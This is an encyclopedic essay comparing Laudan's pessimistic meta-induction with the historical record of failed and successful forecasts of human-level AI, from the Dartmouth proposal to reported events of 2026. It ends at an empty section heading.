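# Laudan's pessimistic meta-induction and the record of failed AI forecasts

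## Laudan's argument and its counterpart about AI forecasts

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument in the philosophy of science. It holds that many scientific theories worked well in their day and later proved false, so the success of present theories is no good reason to think them true. Philosophers associate it above all with Larry Laudan, an American philosopher who published a long attack on the opposing view in 1981.

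Some people make an argument about artificial intelligence that resembles Laudan's, though less closely than it first appears. Since the 1950s, researchers and commentators have made arrival forecasts, which name a date by which human-level AI will exist. (Human-level AI here means a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.) Many of those dates have passed without such a machine, so these people conclude that current arrival forecasts deserve little trust.

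### What Laudan attacked

Scientific realism is the view that our successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. The main argument for it appeals to that success. Physicists predict eclipses to the second and chemists make drugs that work, which would be an astonishing coincidence if the theories they use were badly wrong about the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle.

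In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) split this reasoning into two claims. The first is that if a theory is approximately true, it will explain things well. The second is that if a theory explains things well, it is probably approximately true.

Laudan doubted even the downward claim, because nobody had defined approximate truth clearly enough to show that success follows from it. One definition, in the spirit of Karl Popper, is that a theory is approximately true when it has far more true consequences than false ones. But scientists only ever test some of a theory's consequences, so a theory could meet this definition even if every consequence they tested were false. Laudan was still willing to grant the downward claim for the sake of argument, and his historical evidence bears on the upward one.

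That evidence depends on what counts as success, and Laudan chose a relaxed standard. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked well, meaning that it has explained a variety of things, led to confirmed predictions and had a broad scope. He didn't ask for more because realists want to explain why science in general works, and a very strict standard would count most of science as unsuccessful, leaving them no general success to explain.

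Laudan also needed a way to tell that a past theory was not even approximately true, and for this he used the notion of reference. A term refers if it names something that exists, so "gene" refers and "unicorn" does not. Laudan argued that if nothing like genes existed, no genetic theory could be close to the truth, however well it had done in tests. Realists have to accept this because they interpret a theory's claims about unobservable things literally. A successful theory whose central terms name nothing is therefore successful without being approximately true.

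Laudan listed twelve such theories, including the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of chemistry (phlogiston was the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off) and the caloric theory, which treats heat as a fluid. He added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find about half a dozen once successful theories whose terms do not. This was a guess, which he introduced with "I daresay" and did not support with a count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reasonably asks where the ratio comes from.

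### The aether and the bright spot

The optical aether is probably the hardest of the twelve for a realist to dismiss. In the early nineteenth century, the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel treated light as a wave in an all-pervading medium, the aether, much as sound is a wave in air. Aether theories explained reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarisation.

Fresnel's theory also had a consequence that sounds absurd. A small round disc in front of a point of light should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, where one would expect darkness. Every point on the disc's rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so if light is a wave, the waves that bend round the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it.

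This is a success by Laudan's relaxed standard and by a much stricter one, since the prediction was surprising and could easily have failed. According to Laudan, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell remarked that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists still abandoned it, and special relativity explains what the aether was meant to explain by quite different means. So the central term of Fresnel's theory referred to nothing, and by the realist's own standard the theory was not approximately true, although it had passed a very severe test.

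The atomic theory of the same period is a further problem for the realist. Atoms exist, yet Laudan judged nineteenth-century atomism a dismal failure compared with the aether theories. Anyone in the 1830s who used success as a guide to truth would have wrongly favored the aether theories over atomism.

Laudan's argument also covers theories whose terms refer to real things. Geologists between about 1920 and 1960 explained a good deal about continents while holding that continents never move sideways. Laudan could think of no sense of "approximately true" that would cover a mistake that large.

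### What the argument establishes

Laudan concluded that a theory can succeed without being approximately true, so success gives no warrant for believing that a theory's central terms refer. He did not conclude that present theories are false. At the end of the paper, he cautioned that nothing in it rules out a realist account of science in principle, but he argued that realists had not yet justified their conclusion.

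Many philosophers nevertheless credit Laudan with a stronger argument, that past successful theories were false, so present ones probably are too. Putnam had stated an induction of this kind in 1978, which said that just as no term in the science of fifty or more years ago referred, so it will turn out that no term in today's science refers. He called the induction disastrous and raised it as a threat that realists had to block, not as a view he endorsed. His own defence was a theory of reference on which a word like "electricity" can keep naming the same thing while theories about it change.

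Vecsey (2024), in *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?*, finds the stronger induction in an earlier book by Laudan, *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and notes that philosophers have never agreed on how to read the 1981 paper. Some read it as an induction, others as a deduction from counterexamples. Oliveira (2014), in *Algumas razões para levar a sério a metaindução pessimista*, rejects both readings and calls it a sceptical challenge, which puts the burden of proof back on the realist. On this reading, which best fits Laudan's closing caution, he removes a reason to believe present theories but gives no reason to disbelieve them.

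### Two realist replies

Some realists answered that their view applies only to mature sciences, so humours and crystalline spheres do not count against it. Laudan objected that this reply might be empty, because its defenders tended to define a mature science as one in which each new theory preserves the old one as a special case, which would make "theories in mature sciences survive" true by definition. He also objected that realists had set out to explain why science succeeds, and immature sciences have succeeded for a very long time. He could also point out that the aether belongs to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, and Putnam himself had said that physics is mature if any science is.

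In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave a later reply that concedes more to Laudan and has lasted better. They argued that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that produced it, and that these parts tend to survive when scientists abandon the theory. Fresnel's case supports their argument. Henri Poincaré had observed in 1900 that Fresnel's equations for the strength of reflected light reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, with a different account of what oscillates. John Worrall revived the point in 1989 and concluded that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what the world contains.

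Laudan had partly foreseen this move. He argued in 1981 that if tests confirm only some parts of a theory, then even a very successful theory may contain untested central claims, and these deep claims are the ones realists most want to believe. The philosopher Kyle Stanford later objected that realists rely on hindsight. They use present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is unsurprising that the two lists match. Psillos replied that one can often identify the parts responsible for success independently. For example, Einstein accepted that Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit, and he didn't need his own theory to establish this. The dispute remains open, but the selective reply at least yields a testable claim about each case, which the appeal to maturity does not.

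### The argument about AI

Set out in steps, the argument about AI goes as follows.

1. Since the 1950s, informed people have repeatedly forecast that human-level AI would exist by some date.
2. Where the date has passed, the forecast has proved wrong.
3. Today's forecasters have no method or evidence that makes them much more reliable than their predecessors.
4. Therefore, today's arrival forecasts deserve little trust.

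The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Without it, nothing about current forecasts follows from the earlier failures. In 1976 the philosopher Mary Hesse named the corresponding assumption about science the "principle of no privilege", which holds that our own theories are as liable to radical change as past theories were. Anyone who thinks that forecasters now know something their predecessors did not can accept the first two premises but will reject premise 3.

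The conclusion is also ambiguous in the way that Laudan's was. It may mean that a forecast of human-level AI by 2035 is no reason to expect it by then, or that human-level AI will probably not arrive by 2035. One can accept the first claim, which is weaker, and have no opinion about the second.

People who argue this way usually do so without naming Laudan, and they draw different conclusions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports meeting the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that current projections are therefore likely to be over-optimistic, meaning that their dates are too early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming" and concludes only that uncertainty about dates is warranted. On that view, the range of plausible dates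 should be wide and may extend earlier as well as later.

An early source for the pattern behind the argument is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In most of them he found the same course of events: an early and dramatic success with simple tasks, large claims on the strength of it, unexpected difficulty, and then disappointment. (Pattern recognition, he allowed, had enjoyed no easy early success.)

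Dreyfus's clearest case was translation. A mechanical dictionary existed by 1954, and many workers in the field came to believe that a full translating machine would soon be built. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem. The work mainly showed how hard the problem was, and Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook grim. Dreyfus dismissed the reply that the field was making progress, writing that by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He stressed that he was measuring the field against the expectations of its own workers, not those of eager or hostile outsiders.

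Dreyfus's argument differs from the numbered one in two ways. He was writing too early to have much of a record of missed dates, and he admitted that it was too soon for a definitive test of the best-known predictions, which had until 1967 to come true. He also did not rest his case on the pattern, and spent most of his report trying to explain it.

Chess illustrates the explanation. Through a background awareness of the whole position, a strong player first notices a promising part of the board, and only then counts out moves one by one. The programs of the time could only count out moves, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each move ahead, so they did well only where counting was enough. Half a century later, Muehlhauser judged the report's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote "digital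 computer" where his argument covered only computers programmed with the methods of the time. The explanation therefore supports premise 3 while researchers keep using those methods, but supports it much less once they change them.

### Turing on induction from machines

Alan Turing had made a related point fifteen years before, from the other side of the debate. Some people claimed that a machine would never be able to do some particular thing, such as learn from experience or have a sense of humour. Turing (1950) observed that they seldom supported the claim, and he suspected that they were relying on induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and useful for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing thought that many of these limits came from the very small storage capacity of most machines, so machines with more storage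 need not share them. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

He was objecting to the word "never" and had no missed dates to consider, so his remark does not answer the numbered argument. But it does show that such an induction over past cases fails when all of them shared a condition that no longer holds.

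Doubters have a poor record too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scientists Prevost and Dumas wrote in 1823 that chemists would almost certainly never isolate the colouring matter of blood. Forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin and were studying it. In 1895 the physiologist Charles Richet used the episode to argue for optimism about science, against writers who were declaring it bankrupt. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is deeply sceptical about early dates but concedes the same point about technology. It begins with the experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible, before turning to failed promises in AI, such as those about self-driving cars in 1958 and 2016. A general distrust of experts who make confident predictions would count against both the doubters and the optimists.

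### Where the analogy gives way

Laudan's argument depends on every theory on his list having been successful. Realists treat a theory's success as a sign that it is true, and Laudan lists successful theories that were false. Forecasts of when AI will arrive have no comparable record of success. Nobody has ever inferred from a run of correct forecasts that the next would also be correct, so there is no inference from success to truth for the failed forecasts to undermine.

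The argument about AI forecasts is ordinary reasoning from a track record. Such forecasts have been wrong whenever their dates came due, so one should be wary of the next. People reason the same way about a builder who has missed every completion date, and they need no theory of reference. Forecasting researchers call this taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, without looking at its details. The similar cases are called the reference class. This argument is easier to follow than Laudan's and in some ways harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how large and relevant the reference class is.

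Dreyfus's work already contains most of a closer counterpart to Laudan's argument. Early programs succeeded at checkers and at proving theorems in logic, and experts wrongly took these successes as a sign that general machine intelligence was near. One might conclude that impressive programs are poor evidence that human-level AI is close, much as Laudan concludes that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. This version counts against forecasts based on what current systems can do, but it is much less relevant to forecasts based on, for example, the computing power of the human brain.

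A defender of present forecasts may also reply that the field has matured, because the programs of the 1960s were toys and today's systems are not. Laudan's objection applies here too. The defender must say what the difference is without using the arrival of human-level AI as the test of it, or the reply is empty. But the defender can do this more easily than the realists could. Dreyfus named chess, translation and the reading of print as problems on which the field had stalled, and machines now do all three well. This is a large, independent difference between the two periods. It weakens the case for treating present systems like those of 1965, though it does not by itself show when human-level AI will arrive.

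## What was forecast, from Dartmouth to 2026

The argument about AI rests on the historical claim that people have repeatedly forecast human-level AI and been wrong each time the date came. Most of the famous early forecasts fit this description, but there are fewer of them than their reputation suggests, and some of the most quoted are doubtful or were about something narrower than human-level AI. Since 2022, many forecasters have instead expected too little of AI.

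### What the founders promised

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance toward one or more of these goals in one summer.

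The Dartmouth proposal was too hopeful, but it gave no date for human-level AI, so it was not an arrival forecast. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the founders had thought. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal wildly inaccurate but judge that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day. They add that, by any reasonable measure, one should have trusted it over the criticisms of an outsider like Dreyfus, who turned out to be nearer the truth.

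Herbert Simon, another of the field's pioneers, was more specific. In a 1957 talk he said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, the strongest chess programs still played well below master level in 1968. The first computer to beat the world champion in a match was Deep Blue, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon also predicted that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds, but he dated this broader forecast only to "a visible future".

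The British mathematician I. J. Good forecast human-level AI more than once. In 1959 he guessed that, if someone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (about 1972 to 1989). He thought it more likely than not that someone would. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as around half a billion dollars. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date for this was about 1994, give or take ten years.

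All of these dates have passed, including 2004, the latest year in Good's last range. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date moved sixteen years later, or two years for every year that passed.

Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, without hedging, that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, when AI was still a collection of narrow techniques.

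### Quotations that need care

Muehlhauser traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources, and found that writers commonly exaggerate two of the best known.

The first is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

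The context may not weaken the sentence as much as this suggests. Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, by which each party gains from specialising in what it does relatively best, even if the other party is better at everything. Someone who believed that machines would be able to do any human job could still expect people to keep some of those jobs. On that reading, Simon did forecast something close to human-level AI by 1980, and was wrong. The passage leaves it unclear which reading is right, so it is a poor main example for either side.

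The second quotation is much weaker evidence. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Darrach described, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, but it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

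Minsky later said that he had agreed at the time with McCarthy, who used to joke that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of the joke before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his old views as more cautious than they were. Still, a disputed quotation in an unreliable article should not count as an expired forecast, although the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts it as one.

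### How many experts agreed

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusual in making such forecasts. Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early publications in the field gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

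The best evidence of what experts in general believed is a 1972 survey, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

- 27% said within 20 years.
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

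(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, so a majority of these experts expected human-level AI too soon. But the largest group chose the most distant option and has not been proved wrong. The survey didn't measure how confident the experts were, so we can't distinguish firm predictions from guesses.

Most forecasts in surveys after that one are for dates still to come, so they cannot yet count as failures. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys on the subject since 1972 and write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that every aggregate forecast fell after 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the 1972 figures, in which 59% chose 50 years or less, but it seems a fair description of the later surveys. The 296 researchers they surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

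### The boom of the 1980s

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules of human specialists to one narrow task. Many accounts instead treat the decade as a second round of failed promises about human-level AI. One expert system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

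Researchers at the time tried to calm this enthusiasm. The phrase "AI winter", now the usual name for a collapse in funding and interest, comes from a 1984 panel at which senior scientists warned their colleagues against repeating the exaggerated claims of earlier years. Muehlhauser's evidence is mixed, and he found some grander claims in the business press.

The collection of published forecasts that he used contains only three individual forecasts of something like human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the estimated power of a human brain. Moravec's 1988 forecast, which gave a date of around 2010, also failed. But three forecasts in about twenty years are weak support for the word "repeatedly". The early record of failure comes mostly from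 a few people in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

### Recent forecasts that came too early

Leaders of AI companies have since made new forecasts that failed. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

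AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. On Amodei's forecast, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites a later assessment that put large companies' public estimates at around 25 to 30%.

Only Musk forecast human-level AI, and he predicted something beyond it. Altman's forecast was hedged and seems to have been about a year early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they did 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI is not a typical employer, but a forecast that comes true there a year late is a different sort of failure from Good's.

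Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, four of which were wrong. It covers the most prominent public predictions, so this is not the failure rate of AI forecasts in general. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Most skilled forecasters had thought this very unlikely.

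### Recent forecasts that came too late

Those forecasters took part in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has now partly scored. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant subject or "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasting. Four of the 38 questions with known answers were about how well AI would do on tests. Three of the tests were the standard benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

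| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 9% should happen about one time in eleven, so a single miss of this kind is easy to excuse. Four in a row are harder to excuse, although the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the errors were not independent. The participants were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

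AI researchers were also too slow about mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023. The survey asked when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do them within a year if it chose to. For solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, the combined answers reached a 50% chance only after 27 years, in about 2050. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.)

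It took three years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a large group of AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, on 5 September 2026. This took about 88 hours, plus another 17 to produce a version of the proof that a computer could check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

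Even forecasters who knew about the progress of 2024 and 2025 were surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 experts for forecasts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert was technically right to think this more likely than not, but it happened less than a year into the fifteen-year period.

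Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before, whereas Good's dates had moved later as he waited. These estimates are soft, though. When the researchers asked other participants when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same question, the answer was 2116.

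### Forecasts that were about right

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

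The company set this target, worked towards it and measured the result itself, so its success is a weaker test of foresight than a forecast about what others will do. The measurements also show that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and did nearly all the high-level planning.

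Independent forecasts of the near future have done fairly well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a software test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Their largest error was expecting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion.

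Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of forecasters who expected this to happen later, so one year's accuracy was not enough to tell whose long-range dates to trust.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Some people now hold that human-level AI has arrived. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they rely on levels of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The first level is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance such as an Olympiad gold medal, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best language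 models had reached the first two. In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disagrees. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. His objection has force if human-level AI must match people at virtually every cognitive task, because a few failures of the right kind would rule Astra out. It has less force against Chen and colleagues, who ask for the breadth and depth that we accept as general intelligence in one another.

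No accepted test can settle the matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang gave neither a definition nor a threshold. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments with the standard setup, and 99.9% when the setup preserved the model's reasoning between steps. Sceptics can also change the standard. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls computer scientists saying twenty years ago that they would worry once AI solved Millennium Prize problems, and complains that people now respond to each such event by naming a harder one.

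The dispute does not affect the older forecasts, because the dates that Good and Minsky gave had passed long before anyone could plausibly say that human-level AI existed. Musk's forecast also fails on either view, since it required AI to be smarter than every person, which is more than matching people in general. Resolving the dispute would not settle the 2047 date either, because Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

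This disagreement affects the scoring of forecasts that named 2026 or a year soon after. If Chen and colleagues are right, anyone who forecast human-level AI by 2026 was correct, and not every such forecast that has come due has failed, but if Walsh is right, that forecast failed as the earlier ones did. The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided the problem by making the philosopher Nick Bostrom the judge. They asked whether he would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

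## Armstrong and Sotala's studies of AI predictions

The best-known forecasts are a poor guide to forecasts in general, because people remember the most striking failures. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this problem by collecting and tallying as many forecasts as possible. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They concluded that experts disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive, and that expert forecasts looked just like both non-expert forecasts and forecasts that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was later found to depend on a spreadsheet error, and the comparison with failed forecasts shows less than it seems to.

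### How they got their numbers

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 predicted when AI would arrive. Because these predictions took many forms, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year using the following rules.

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
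- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the entry was a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something less than human-level AI, or for something well beyond it, he took that date without correcting it.

Some entries needed a judgement call. "Within thirty years" might mean any time in the next thirty years or about thirty years from now. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later review of the same data by a research project on the future of AI, gives an extreme case. If one person says that AI will come in about 100 years and another says within about 100 years, they probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could put their dates 50 years apart.

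### What they found

Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common, and seven dates were later than 2100. In their 2014 paper with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Armstrong and Sotala excluded those seven and found that the rest had a standard deviation of 26 years. Some of this spread is to be expected, since people made the forecasts over six decades. But if two people predict dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever human-level AI arrives.

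Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. One is that forecasters always predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, because that is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Of the 62 forecasts Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they labelled "non-expert". They called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory.

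The other theory, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict human-level AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these placed human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory looks false. AI Impacts later tested whether older people predicted fewer years until human-level AI, as the theory implies, and found almost no correlation with age (−0.017).

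Finally, Armstrong and Sotala looked at the 15 expired forecasts, most of which dated from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. They found that the horizons of these forecasts followed much the same pattern as the others, and inferred that recent forecasters might well be making the same errors as their predecessors.

### Why they expected poor forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to distrust these forecasts before they looked at any data. Psychologists have found that experts tend to do well when a task is repetitive, when they can break the problem into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day and can repeat this thousands of times. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out.

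Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition on the list they used clearly favoured AI forecasters, namely that people expect and tolerate errors. They thought a forecaster could still do better by splitting up the problem, building an explicit model, or making short-term predictions as a check. Some forecasters did this, but a surprising number relied on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by effort ("grind") from progress by insight. People can predict the first kind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their makers' estimates are rarely absurd. Progress by insight is much harder to predict because it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

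Many forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, like Moravec's, rest on the growth of computing power and so assume that building it takes only effort. Armstrong and Sotala objected that such forecasters must first show that no new ideas are needed, and that many don't. They thought that people who expected to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer were among the few who had shown this convincingly.

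### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (they misdated it to 1885). They asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would solve it. They offered only one clue, its age, which suggested that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved".

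The proof of November 2026 came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he discovered it while working with Claude, the company's AI model, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

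Armstrong and Sotala's hint was reasonable in 2012 and held for another thirteen years, but it offered no way to know when to stop relying on it. The hypothesis had gone unproved for 153 years in 2012 and 166 years in 2025. Someone who reasoned only from its age would have given nearly the same answer in both years, although in 2025 the proof was only a year away.

Forecasters who could use other evidence also expected a longer wait. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the website Metaculus were still in the 2040s in July 2026, and were around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users do not keep their forecasts current, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

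The clearest warning was partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on a single line. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that one should no longer be sure of such things, since AI had already shown that the points lie within 3/8 of the line.

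The same reasoning applies to human-level AI. Decades of missed dates are a reason not to expect it in any particular year without further evidence. But they cannot show whether the current year is the last year of waiting. Judging that requires looking at what is happening in the field.

One important difference between the two cases is that, as Armstrong and Sotala noted, mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, but nobody could list the insights that human-level AI would require. The proof makes their distinction between effort and insight less useful than it was in 2012. If an AI model can supply new ideas, then spending more on computing may add insight as well as effort.

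### The mislabelled column

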